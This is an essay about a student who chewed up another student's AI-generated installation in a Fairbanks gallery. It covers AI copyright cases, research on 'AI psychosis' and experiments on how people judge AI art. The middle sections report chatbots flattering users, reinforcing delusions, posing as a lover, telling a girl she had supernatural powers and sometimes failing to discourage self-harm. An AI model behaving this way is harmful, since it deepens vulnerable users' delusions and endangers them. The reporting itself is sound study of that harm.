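The leading case is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture with his AI system listed as its only author. In 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him, holding that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being". The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on 2 March 2026, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). The ruling is narrower than many headlines suggested, because it concerned a machine named as the author, whereas Dwyer would have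 named himself. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) treats the question of machine authorship as apparently settled, but the question of how far a person can claim what they made with AI as open.

*Allen v. Perlmutter*, in the federal court in Colorado, may settle that question. Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won the digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He says he used more than 600 prompts. According to McBrayer's *Generative AI, Human Inputs, and Copyright Protection*, a law firm's summary of the case, the Copyright Office refused to register the picture in December 2022 and upheld the refusal twice in 2023. Allen sued in September 2024. His argument compares using AI to using a camera, according to a headline in Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*.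 Courts have long accepted that photographers are authors even though the camera produces the image.

The U.S. Copyright Office's lawyers gave the government's answer in *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on 16 January, three days after Granger's arrest. They argued that a prompt supplies an idea, which copyright has never protected, and that the software decides what the picture looks like. They also argued that neither choosing a favourite result nor working hard makes someone an author, so the number of prompts Allen typed doesn't matter. But the Office accepted that Allen's later changes in Photoshop were his own. It said that he could probably have registered the picture if he had agreed to exclude the part that Midjourney made, and that it has registered thousands of works made with the help of AI.

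The camera comparison has some merit because photographers also leave a great deal to the machine, but they choose where to stand and when to press the button, and can usually predict roughly what they will get. The main question is how much control a prompt gives. The Office argues that it doesn't give enough, relying partly on Midjourney's documentation. That could change as the tools get better at following instructions, and a conclusion about the software Allen used in 2022 might not apply to the version of ChatGPT that Dwyer used.

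Judge William J. Martínez does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. McBrayer expected a decision in the second or third quarter of the year. On 7 July, Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) still described Allen as asking the court to overturn the refusal.

If the Office is right, Dwyer probably isn't the author of any picture that came straight out of ChatGPT. The Alaska Current quotes him as saying that he made the pictures "in collaboration with artificial intelligence", which a lawyer for Granger would have used against him. He might have had a stronger claim to anything he drew, photographed or retouched himself, if he did any of that. He could also have claimed the selection and arrangement, since he chose the 160 pictures and hung them in a grid of 32 by 5. The Office protected a similar contribution in *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with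 AI-generated pictures, where it covered the author's text and her selection and arrangement of the images, but not the images themselves. That probably wouldn't have been enough for VARA, which protects particular kinds of object and not arrangements as such.

Dwyer didn't need the Visual Artists Rights Act (VARA) to sue Granger. The act is most useful to artists who have sold a work and want to stop its new owner from damaging it. Dwyer still owned his pictures, so he could have sued for their cost under ordinary property law, without proving that he was their author. But once he had sworn that $220 was enough, he would have had a hard time asking for more.

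## The damaged work and the clinical evidence on AI psychosis

The installation Granger attacked was about an experience Dwyer says he had while using AI. He says a chatbot was acting as his therapist and he fell in love with it. Everything publicly known about the episode comes from him. Neither Hahn nor Warren reports a diagnosis, a date for the episode or anything the chatbot wrote, and neither quotes a clinician who treated him.

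### What Dwyer put on the wall

Dwyer told Warren that the chatbot in the pictures represented his "Jungian shadow". In Carl Jung's psychology, the shadow is the part of the personality that a person represses, often negative but also creative. On that reading, Dwyer had fallen for something that was partly himself, which would explain why some of the pictures blend him with the chatbot.

In his artist statement, Dwyer wrote that the work was about identity and "crafting false memories of relationships", and that he had made it "before, during and after a state of AI psychosis". The Polaroid format suits this subject because people keep instant photographs as proof that they were somewhere with someone, and Dwyer's pictures look like souvenirs of a relationship with a partner who has no body. He also meant them as a warning about AI psychosis, which he called a growing trend that could be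 "dangerous or unpredictable" and could affect his viewers too.

Dwyer says the episode came after many years of working with AI. If his account is right, that experience didn't protect him. But some of it was with image generators such as Artbreeder, and using those is poor preparation for a chatbot that retains what the user has just confided.

The day after the protest, Dwyer told Hahn that making art leaves both the artist and the work vulnerable, and that this makes the work seem "more alive". The installation was whole again by 16 January, but Hahn doesn't explain whether Dwyer reprinted the lost pictures or made new ones. Only reprints would have restored his record of the episode, because he would have made any new pictures after it.

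### What clinicians mean by the term

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. Its main symptoms include hallucinations and delusions (beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence). *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "AI-associated psychosis" for psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen in association with intensive chatbot use. Some researchers prefer "AI-associated delusions" because nearly all the reported cases involve delusions and few involve hallucinations.

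Three themes recur in those cases. Some people believe they are having a spiritual awakening or uncovering hidden truths, some believe the AI is conscious or godlike, and some become intensely attached to the chatbot and believe it loves them back. Most cases start with ordinary, harmless use.

Dwyer's story is closest to the romantic theme, but falling in love with a chatbot isn't in itself a delusion. Believing that the chatbot loved him back would be, but his published remarks don't show whether he believed that. Au Yeung and colleagues warn that the public already uses "AI psychosis" for intense emotional dependence, which may be more like an addiction, and for mania without psychosis. Dwyer may have meant the clinical sense or this looser one.

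AI psychosis isn't a diagnosis, so a psychiatrist can use an existing one, such as acute and transient psychotic disorder, and record the chatbot as a possible trigger. People who want a separate category argue that it would prompt doctors to ask about chatbots and give researchers an agreed definition for counting cases. They also think the phenomenon is partly new. Patients have long had delusions about technology, such as believing that a television was sending them messages, but a chatbot can reply to them and suggest interpretations.

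The main objection to the name "AI psychosis" is that it implies a cause nobody has established. It may also stigmatise people, or lead them to interpret their experiences through a label they first saw online. For now the objectors have the better case, because doctors can ask about chatbots and researchers can agree on a definition without creating a new disorder.

### How a chatbot could feed a delusion

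In 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis, according to *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review. The usual explanation today starts with sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users and flatter them. Sycophancy comes partly from training. Developers pay people to rate a model's answers, then adjust the model to produce more of what the raters liked. Raters tend to like answers that match their own beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true.

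In a long conversation, this agreement can build on itself. A user mentions an odd idea, and the chatbot agrees and adds some detail. The user repeats the expanded idea, which is now part of the conversation, and the chatbot expands it again. Au Yeung and colleagues call this an "echo chamber of one". *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to the user. In its provisional account, a person's existing vulnerabilities and habits of use combine with the chatbot's sycophancy and tendency to make things up.

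Even a user who reasons well can spiral into delusion, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), which presents the first formal model of the process. An ideal Bayesian is an imaginary reasoner who always adjusts a belief exactly as much as the evidence warrants. As a simplified example, suppose a woman gives a strange idea a 1% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 99. She assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true idea as with a false one, so she doubles the odds each time it agrees. After seven agreeing replies the odds are 128 to 99, or about 56%, and after ten she is 91% sure.

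Her arithmetic is correct, but her assumption about the chatbot is wrong. If it would have agreed with her whether or not she was right, its replies were not evidence, and her confidence should still be 1%. The example shows how a healthy person could be misled, but not how often this happens.

### Evidence from patients

The most detailed evidence comes from doctors' reports on single patients. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who arrived at an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. The chatbot appeared to have reinforced his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but the doctors attributed the episode itself to substance use.

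*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages she had sent to a chatbot over the previous three months. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and its answers to her questions about past lives suggested that she had supernatural powers. By the time she reached hospital, she had delusions of grandeur and was hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians. She also had cold symptoms and a slight fever, and had not slept for a week, so her doctors investigated extensively for a physical illness.

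The chat logs make these reports valuable because doctors can read what the chatbot wrote instead of relying on a patient's memory. But doctors can't tell from the logs whether the man or the girl would have become just as ill without the chatbot.

The Human Line Project, which collects accounts of AI psychosis, has documented almost 300 cases, and *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling* cites at least 14 deaths linked to serious ones. These cases are reason enough to take the problem seriously, but collecting more of them won't show how common it is. The most dramatic cases are the most likely to reach a journalist or a medical journal, and nobody has counted the heavy users who come to no harm.

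Studies of hospital records start with a defined group of patients, so they can at least attempt to estimate a rate. The largest, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, October 2026), covered 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers searched the notes of patients with a psychotic disorder for AI-related words, then read the matches. They found 28 patients whose chatbot use had apparently made their psychosis worse, or 0.013% of the full group.

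Most of the 28 had received psychiatric treatment before. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 and set off new symptoms in only three previously healthy people. Another 28 patients had delusions that involved AI but no record of using a chatbot. People can evidently have delusions about AI without talking to a chatbot, which is a reason to be careful about blaming the chatbot whenever a patient mentions one.

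Seventeen of the 28 patients in the AI psychosis group, about 61%, were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 patients whose chatbot use was harmless. Bergson and colleagues think that people early in a psychotic illness may be especially vulnerable. That is plausible, but doctors may also question new patients more than those they have known for years, and so hear more about chatbots.

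The timing of the cases is also suggestive. Twenty-four of the 28 (86%) date from after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model the company later acknowledged was sycophantic. Those 23 months make up only a little over half of the study period. But over the same months, many more people began using chatbots and more doctors began writing about them.

An earlier Danish study led by Østergaard covered a wider range of harm. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, which found 38 who seemed to have been harmed by chatbot use. Worsened delusions were the most common problem, and others included suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. Some patients had used chatbots in ways that may have helped them, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. Østergaard calls the 38 "the tip of the iceberg" because the search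 could find only cases that someone had recorded. He also says a causal link is difficult to prove.

He is probably right that both studies missed cases, because doctors didn't routinely ask about chatbots. So neither percentage is a good estimate of how common the problem is, even among psychiatric patients. To find out whether chatbots cause psychosis, researchers would need to follow heavy users and otherwise similar people over time and compare how many in each group become ill.

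### How chatbots answer delusional messages

Chatbots themselves are easier to study, since a researcher can send the same message to several models without putting a patient at risk. *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (Shen, Hamati and colleagues, 2026) tested each of three versions of ChatGPT in August 2025 with 79 messages containing signs of psychosis and 79 ordinary ones. Clinicians rated the 474 replies without knowing which version had written them.

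All three versions did much worse on the psychotic messages. For the free version, Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT unwittingly reinforces users’ psychotic ideations* reports that the odds of a less appropriate rating were 43 times as high as for ordinary messages, while PsyPost's *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* puts the figure at almost 26. Neither article explains the discrepancy. PsyPost's headline also confuses odds with likelihood. If 5% of replies to ordinary messages were poor, odds 26 times as high would mean that about 58% of replies to psychotic messages were poor, nearly 12 times the rate.

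*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond over a conversation lasting weeks, which a single message can't show. The researchers wrote 30 daily messages from an isolated, sleepless man who becomes more and more suspicious of technology, including the AI he is talking to, and sent them to 15 models in late 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the possibility of a mental health problem on day 3 and told him to stop talking to it and get help, which the researchers considered premature. GPT-4o didn't raise the possibility until day 22, and four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, never did.

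Models that recognised the problem didn't always give useful advice. By day 21, GPT-5.1 Instant was consistently treating the man's state as a clinical problem, but it kept offering him its own support and never suggested a break from the chatbot. Sterna and colleagues ran the script only once per model, and the man's messages stayed the same whatever the model replied, whereas a real user might have calmed down or got worse faster.

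*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations instead of a script. Eighteen people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically gave the researchers their chat histories, mostly with GPT-4o. The researchers chose 589 stretches of conversation, replayed them to newer models and had another AI model check each reply for 16 harmful or protective behaviours. The table gives the share of replies that showed each type of behaviour.

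| Type of behaviour | Original chats | GPT-4o, replayed | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting delusions | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Flattery and agreement | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Acting as a friend or lover | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Helping with harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

The original rates are high partly because the researchers chose harmful passages. When they gave GPT-4o the same passages again, it did considerably better than it had in the original chats, so the replayed figures are the fairer comparison for OpenAI's later GPT-5.4. By that measure, GPT-5.4 was much safer, though still far from perfect. But newer models weren't always better, since GPT-4o supported delusions more often than the older GPT-4 Turbo.

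Moore and colleagues found that when a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the model failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies, rising to 41.1% when it received 350 more earlier messages. This is some of the best support for the idea of a slow spiral, because the researchers changed only how much of the conversation the model received.

These tests show that chatbots do what the proposed mechanism requires, and that the behaviour varies widely between models. They can't show that a reply made anyone ill. They also can't reveal much about Dwyer's case, because he hasn't publicly said which version of ChatGPT he was using or released his conversations.

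### OpenAI's weekly estimate

The most widely quoted number comes from OpenAI's post *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025. The company estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be about 560,000 people. The signs appear in about 0.01% of messages, a figure that Raicu also quotes in *About Chatbot Psychosis*. OpenAI cautioned that the numbers were rough and that its risk categories overlapped, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

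Half a million people a week is alarming, but the number doesn't measure harm from ChatGPT. Any group of 800 million people will include many with a psychotic or bipolar illness, and some of them will write to a chatbot while they are unwell. Judging whether 0.07% is high requires knowing what share of similar people who don't use ChatGPT show the same signs in a week. OpenAI gave no such comparison, so ChatGPT's effect could be large or close to zero.

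OpenAI's estimate is about five times the 0.013% that Bergson and colleagues write "converges with" it. The two figures also measure different things. OpenAI's covers possible signs among all users in one week, while theirs covers documented cases among psychiatric patients over more than three years. The 38 Danish patients come to 0.07% of their group, which matches OpenAI's percentage only by accident.

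In the same post, OpenAI announced a recent update had reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. Shen and colleagues found no difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5, but they ran their test two months before the announcement, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

### A warning made with the tool

The evidence makes Dwyer's warning reasonable, though it can't confirm his story. Chatbots sometimes encourage delusions, and some patients have become more ill while using them. His claim that viewers are "not immune" goes beyond what the studies found, since most of the patients in the Tennessee records already had a psychiatric history.

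Granger therefore tore up a work about the dangers of AI to protest against AI. He was worried about what AI does to art, and Dwyer about what a chatbot had done to his mind, but their ideas overlap more than the protest suggests, because both involve the difference between AI and a person. After prosecutors dropped the case, Granger told KUAC that AI art has no substance "because it's not made by somebody", and Dwyer's pictures were about what can happen to a man who treats a chatbot as a person.

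Willsrud, who called the protest "brilliant", didn't think Dwyer's warning worked. She told The Alaska Current that anyone who wants to make a point about the evil of AI has to "actually prove a point". She argued against using AI partly on environmental grounds, saying that an artist who generates pictures to show that it is harmful adds to the harm.

That objection would be strong if the work were meant only to condemn AI, but Dwyer also defends AI as a tool for artists. When Warren pressed him about still using it after the episode, he smiled and said, "I'm trying to wean myself off." He sounds more like someone describing a habit he hasn't broken than like a campaigner. Using AI made sense for that purpose, because any picture he made with ChatGPT during the episode was a product of it rather than a memory of it painted after his recovery.

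Willsrud's claim about the effect on viewers is better supported. None of the reports mentions labels showing which pictures came from before, during or after the episode. Without the title and the artist statement, a visitor would have had little reason to take 160 small AI-generated pictures as a warning about AI. Granger knew by the day of his arraignment that the work was "very personal", but no one has reported whether he read the statement before he started eating.

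## Granger's reasons, Dwyer's replies and how well they hold

Granger's protest rested on the claims that AI has no place in art and that this justified destroying Dwyer's pictures. People who argued about the protest often treated these as one claim. The student paper Augsburg Echo (2026) described some people online praising Granger's stance against AI as brave, while others replied that Dwyer's work was personal and more than "AI slop". The two sides were partly addressing different questions. Dwyer would have owned his pictures even if they were slop, and an artist can make a sincere work about illness with a tool that wrongs other artists.

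### Effort, process and criticism

Granger told Warren that, as an artist, he found it "insulting" to see something of "such little effort" beside the other pieces in the gallery. He had never met Dwyer and was judging by the 160 small prints on the wall, which don't show how long anyone spent on them. Hahn said in her radio interview, carried by Alaska Public Media, that Dwyer had put "a lot of time and effort" into the work, but she gave no details.

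Even if Granger guessed right, effort is a poor test of what counts as art. A photographer can take a great picture in a fraction of a second, and in 1859 the poet Charles Baudelaire dismissed photography as a refuge for painters too lazy to finish their training. Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain* (1917), a factory-made urinal with a false signature, helped lead to conceptual art, in which the idea matters more than the object. Granger also calls his own 21-minute performance a work of art. People tend to value a work more when they think it was hard to make, but that doesn't show that art requires effort.

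The effort a picture takes also changes with the tools. Heer quotes the critic Walter Benjamin's remark that artists strive for effects that only later technology can produce "without effort." Heer's own example is Freeman, the collage artist who moved from photocopiers to AI-written software. Heer thought the new work clearly continued the old, but Freeman's library residency was still controversial.

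Granger thinks the process of making art is often more important than the finished product. If the process is just typing a prompt, he said, it "takes away from the accomplishments of other talented artists". Many conceptual artists would agree with him about process without accepting his conclusion. From the late 1960s, Sol LeWitt wrote instructions for wall drawings and had other people draw them, and a prompt is also a written instruction. But LeWitt's instructions settled most of what mattered about a drawing, while an image generator fills in nearly everything that a short prompt leaves out.

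This argument fits Dwyer's work poorly because he made some of the pictures during the episode they depict, so the process was part of the subject. A visitor might still find them dull, but someone who values process over product should hesitate to dismiss them on sight. Granger also complained that prompting hurts art by "commercializing that finished product". ChatGPT is a commercial product, but Dwyer exhibited his pictures in a free student show.

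Granger's most interesting argument is that art has to be open to improvement through criticism. He accepts that someone can respond to criticism of an AI picture by changing the prompt and choosing from a new batch, but he doesn't think this compares with what happens to "a real piece of art". As a definition, this rules out too much, since a photographer can't retake a moment that has passed. Criticism could also improve *Shadow Searching*. Dwyer could have answered Willsrud's complaint, for instance, by labelling the pictures by stage of the episode, without altering any of them.

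A stronger version of the argument concerns the artist more than the picture. A painter who hears that the hands look wrong has to learn to paint hands, and keeps the skill, while someone who asks an AI for another picture may get better hands but learn only which words to try next. That is a good reason for an art department to limit AI in a beginners' class, but a weaker reason to keep it out of a graduate exhibition, particularly when the artist worked for years without it.

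### What "0 Calories" means

Granger told KUAC that he called his video "0 Calories" because he had been eating something with "little to no substance", and AI art has none because nobody made it. The title also works literally, since people can't digest the cellulose in paper, but that is just as true of a print of a handmade drawing.

Granger made this argument more carefully in January. After taking back "zero substance" and calling Dwyer's work "very personal", he said that such art loses some of its substance because the artist didn't make it himself. That claim is easier to defend. A man can send his wife an apology written by ChatGPT and mean every word, and she may still feel that something is missing. Dwyer's pictures have a similar weakness. The story was his, but the software supplied many of the small details that a painter would have used to show how the chatbot looked to him.

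Dwyer's own contribution is best compared to collage. The Berlin artist Hannah Höch cut up magazines full of other people's photographs, and the results are accepted as hers because she chose the pieces and decided how they fitted together. Dwyer also chose and arranged his pictures, and copyright law protects selection and arrangement more readily than other parts of such work. But a plain grid of 32 by 5 shows much less of the artist's judgment than one of Höch's collages, so the case for calling the work his depends more on how he chose the 160 pictures, which he hasn't explained publicly.

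Granger admitted to Warren that there was no "perfect argument" because "at its core art is subjective", though he also said that many people would agree with him that AI isn't art. People can reasonably hold strong views about art that they can't prove, so the admission doesn't refute his view, but it is a much bigger problem for his decision to destroy the work.

### Other people's art

Warren asked about AI companies scraping other artists' work, or copying it in bulk from the internet. Granger said this was part of why he spat the paper out, because AI "chews up and spits out art made by other people".

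If Dwyer's pictures came from other people's art, many people helped make them, which fits badly with Granger's claim that nobody did. Granger could answer that the pictures were shown under Dwyer's name and not theirs, but his complaint would then be about credit rather than empty art.

The first half of the metaphor is fair. The law firm Milbank notes that Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, has admitted using at least some pictures from the photo agency Getty Images in training. OpenAI says it trained its image model on pictures from the internet. "Spits out" is less accurate, because it suggests that the output contains pieces of the originals. Image generators have sometimes produced near-copies of training pictures, but they normally make new images.

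Training an image generator on a picture also leaves the original intact, whereas Granger destroyed the prints by chewing them. But Dwyer had his installation back on the wall within three days, while an illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator may never get them back.

### The lawsuits over training

*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that, as of early November 2026, American courts hadn't settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work without permission. Tulane Law School's *Is Training an AI Model Infringing?* counts more than 100 pending copyright suits against AI companies. Copyright owners argue that the companies copy their works to build systems that compete with them. The companies reply that training is fair use because it puts the works to a new purpose. Brian Frye, the law professor interviewed in the Tulane article, adds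 that training analyses patterns across many works and that copyright doesn't protect those patterns.

*Andersen v. Stability AI* is the suit closest to Granger's complaint. Three visual artists filed it in January 2023 as a proposed class action, seeking to sue on behalf of other artists as well as themselves. They allege that the companies they sued trained on billions of scraped images, according to Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI*. Judge William Orrick threw out most of their first complaint that October but let them rewrite it.

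In August 2024 he allowed two ambitious theories to go forward. One is that the trained model is an infringing copy of the artists' work, and the other is that distributing the model counts as distributing the work. According to JIPEL, a New York University law journal, he said that both depend on whether the model contains the artists' pictures in some form, and that he would return to that question later.

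At that stage the court expected a trial in September 2026. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that there is now no trial date. Orrick will hold a hearing on 29 September 2027 to consider whether the case can proceed as a class action and whether he can decide any of it without a trial. He wrote that he didn't expect to allow more delays. All four defendants, Stability AI, Midjourney, Runway and the art-sharing site DeviantArt, still face copyright claims.

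Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. and other studios are suing Midjourney in a separate case that may reveal more about what image generators are trained on. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) describes an order of 29 September 2026 requiring Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers all the pictures and video it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. A named person must also swear that the company left nothing out.

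Getty has sued Stability AI in Britain and the United States. In the British case, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place there, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. The High Court then ruled in November 2025 that Stable Diffusion is not an infringing copy, because the model doesn't store Getty's pictures. That ruling counts against the artists' theory in *Andersen*, but it applies British law, and Hogan Lovells lists an appeal as pending. In the American case, Judge Trina Thompson refused in April 2026 to dismiss most of Getty's claims, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Getty Images Stability AI Ruling 2026* (2026). She had already scheduled the trial for January 2028, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Thompson sets scheduling order in Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025).

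The fair use rulings so far concern text. In June 2025 two federal judges in California sided with AI companies that had trained on books, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that both decisions depended on their facts. On 29 September 2026 the first appeals court to consider the question ruled against Ross Intelligence, an AI legal search startup. The court specified that the case was not about generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Not all writers welcome the decision, and Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls it a disservice to fair use.

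Dwyer used ChatGPT, whose maker, OpenAI, is not a defendant in *Andersen*. A victory for the artists would make OpenAI's training harder to defend, but it wouldn't decide whether that training was lawful. Nobody has reported an accusation that Dwyer copied a particular artist.

### Dwyer's lens and tax

Dwyer didn't deny that AI depends on other people's art. He told Warren that AI is "a lens and it's viewing humanity". He said some people would see that as stealing from artists, but that it could also be seen as "an extension of humanity".

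At its best, this is a good answer to the charge that nobody made Dwyer's pictures. A model trained on the work of millions of people reflects what those people thought worth depicting, including their ideas of romance and machines. When Dwyer asked for pictures of a chatbot he had loved, he got something close to the ideas those people shared. That suits a work about a man who found intimacy in a system built from other people's words.

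But if millions of people made the pictures, it is fair to ask what they are owed. Dwyer's comparison to a lens fits that question poorly, because a lens takes nothing from what it is pointed at. He addressed the question more directly when he said AI art "might be a tax on the artists". He added that tax is "nonconsensual", that some people call it theft, and that "we're going to have to wrestle with" this.

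Dwyer is more candid here than most defenders of AI, because he accepts that artists are giving something up and that nobody asked them. The best case for the comparison is that a compulsory contribution can be fair when everyone benefits from what it funds. But taxpayers can vote out the government that taxes them, and their money goes into a public budget, whereas artists had no vote on how AI companies trained their systems, and most of the revenue goes to those companies. Taken seriously, the comparison is an argument for paying artists, perhaps from a levy on AI companies. Several countries already put a levy on copying equipment and share the proceeds among rights holders. Warren doesn't report Dwyer suggesting anything like this.

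Granger's best argument is the one about training, and Dwyer accepts its main premise. It is a reason to object to how companies built the tool, but it gives no reason to think Dwyer's pictures weren't art, because it would apply equally to a brilliant AI picture and a lazy one.

### Whether any of this justified the damage

Dwyer compared the protest to slashing someone's tires to protest the oil industry. The driver, who supports the industry in a small way, has to buy new tires, but the industry loses nothing, just as OpenAI lost nothing from the protest in Fairbanks.

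Granger has a partial answer. He objected to AI pictures hanging beside "these real great pieces", and he destroyed pictures that Dwyer had chosen to show in a gallery. That makes his target less arbitrary than the tires on a stranger's parked car, which isn't a public statement about oil.

That answer works only if Dwyer's installation was the target, and Granger has mostly said that it wasn't. Hahn reports that Granger said he acted to oppose Dwyer's use of ChatGPT, but also that he was protesting "the school's AI policy specifically" and opposed AI in art, not Dwyer himself. The university let departments set their own rules, and the College of Liberal Arts let teachers decide whether students could use AI in class. Nobody has reported that Dwyer broke any rule. If the policy was the target, Granger damaged a student's work over a decision the university had made, and the comparison with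 the tires fits well.

Granger was probably sincere when he said he had nothing against Dwyer. That makes the act less spiteful, but it did not reduce Dwyer's loss. Dwyer is also unusually hard to separate from his work, because the pictures showed his face and were about his illness.

Dwyer told Warren that he had first wanted to press charges because the act "violates the sanctity of the gallery". "Sanctity" is a grand word, but there is a practical reason for the principle. Artists hang fragile and personal work within reach of strangers because they trust them not to touch it. The rule against touching has to protect bad art as well as good, since visitors will always disagree about which is which. Granger's admission that art is subjective counts heavily against him. If there is no perfect argument that AI pictures aren't art, one visitor's opinion doesn't justify removing them for everyone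 else.

Dwyer's remark that vulnerability makes art seem more alive doesn't weaken this, because someone can value the risk in showing work without agreeing to have it destroyed.

Dwyer nevertheless saw the appeal of the idea. "It would have been an awesome performance piece", he said, one that captured the problems with AI art and artists. Warren doesn't say what would have made it one, but adds that Dwyer didn't accept the protest as an excuse for destroying his work, so he presumably meant that Granger needed his consent. In a famous precedent from 1953, Robert Rauschenberg asked Willem de Kooning for a drawing so that he could make a work by erasing it. De Kooning disliked the idea but gave him one, and *Erased de Kooning Drawing* is now in a museum. Granger could have asked Dwyer for some prints. Dwyer might have refused, but given his comment, it's easy to imagine him agreeing.

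Granger said he ate the pictures because he "needed something that would elicit a reaction" so that the protest could reach more people. He denied trying to go viral and said he had only wanted the campus's attention. The two statements are compatible, but neither explains why he needed Dwyer's prints. He could have generated and printed his own pictures and eaten them in front of the installation. Chewing and spitting them out would have had almost the same symbolism. He would probably have got less attention, since the arrest was a large part of the story, but that means he got the extra attention by eating someone else's work.

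Other artists have protested by withdrawing their own work. *Filter or faux paus?* (Poli, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 Christine Texiera, a Massachusetts artist, took her paintings and notecards out of a gallery because she disagreed with its policies on altered photographs. Granger had nothing in the Fairbanks show to withdraw, but he could have picketed it, written to the student paper or gone to the student senate before the protest instead of a week after it. None of the reports mentions him first trying any of these ways to change the policy.

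Granger acted openly and was prepared to accept a fine, as people usually expect of someone who breaks the law for a cause. He told Warren that the protest "had to be done". In February he told KUAC that he probably wouldn't do it again because a repeat wouldn't have the same impact.

### Quintyne's distinction

Quintyne defended the act more strongly than Granger's description of it as a protest. She told The Alaska Current that a protest can be a reaction but also needs goals and demands, and that Granger had simply seen the exhibition, felt something and acted on it. She called the result a "reactionary" political statement, apparently meaning that it was a reaction and not that Granger's politics were conservative, and she didn't intend the word as a put-down.

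Granger had a goal of sorts, since he says he was protesting the university's AI policy. But he answered bystanders only with gestures, and there is no report of a sign or a written statement, so a visitor watching might not have known that the protest concerned university policy. On 20 January, according to Hahn, he urged the student senators to support stronger AI policies for the College of Liberal Arts. That was closer to a demand, so by Quintyne's definition the protest arguably began that evening.

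The distinction is useful because a demand gives other people a way to respond. If Granger had asked the university to change its policy and threatened to eat the pictures otherwise, the university could have answered him and Dwyer could have taken his work down. Granger gave Dwyer no warning and made no demand he could agree to.

Quintyne thought the act was justified anyway, because it went viral and put pressure on the university. She was judging it by its results, though, and Granger says he hadn't expected the story to leave the campus. Quintyne said she understood how painful Dwyer's loss was, as people had stolen and destroyed her own work, which had no digital copy. But she was more concerned about the harm that data centres do to communities of colour, and she wanted Dwyer to testify against any proposed for Fairbanks.

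## Experiments and surveys on how people judge AI-made images

Granger judged Dwyer's pictures partly by how little effort he thought they had taken, and many people react in a similar but milder way. On average, people rate a picture lower when they believe AI made it than when they believe a person did. The drop is fairly small for how much they like the picture, and larger for the skill they see in it and the price they think it is worth.

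### What an AI label does to a picture

Most of this evidence comes from label experiments, in which researchers show people pictures labeled as made by a human or by AI. They usually assign the labels at random, so some people see a picture labeled as human work and others see the same picture labeled as AI work. If the average ratings differ, the label must be responsible. The method requires deceiving people about who made at least some of the pictures.

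Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023), in *Humans versus AI*, analysed ratings from 149 people recruited online. The 30 pictures, half abstract and half showing recognisable things, came from Artbreeder, a tool Dwyer had also tried. AI had made all 30, but each person saw about half labelled "human-created". Participants scored every picture from 1 to 5 for how much they liked it, how beautiful and profound it was, and how much it would be worth in money.

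Pictures labeled as human-made scored higher on all four measures. Psychologists often express such a gap as d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and by convention they call 0.2 small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. Here d was 0.17 for liking, 0.22 for beauty, 0.47 for profundity and 0.61 for worth. The label had little effect on how much people liked a picture, but a much larger effect on how profound and valuable they thought it was.

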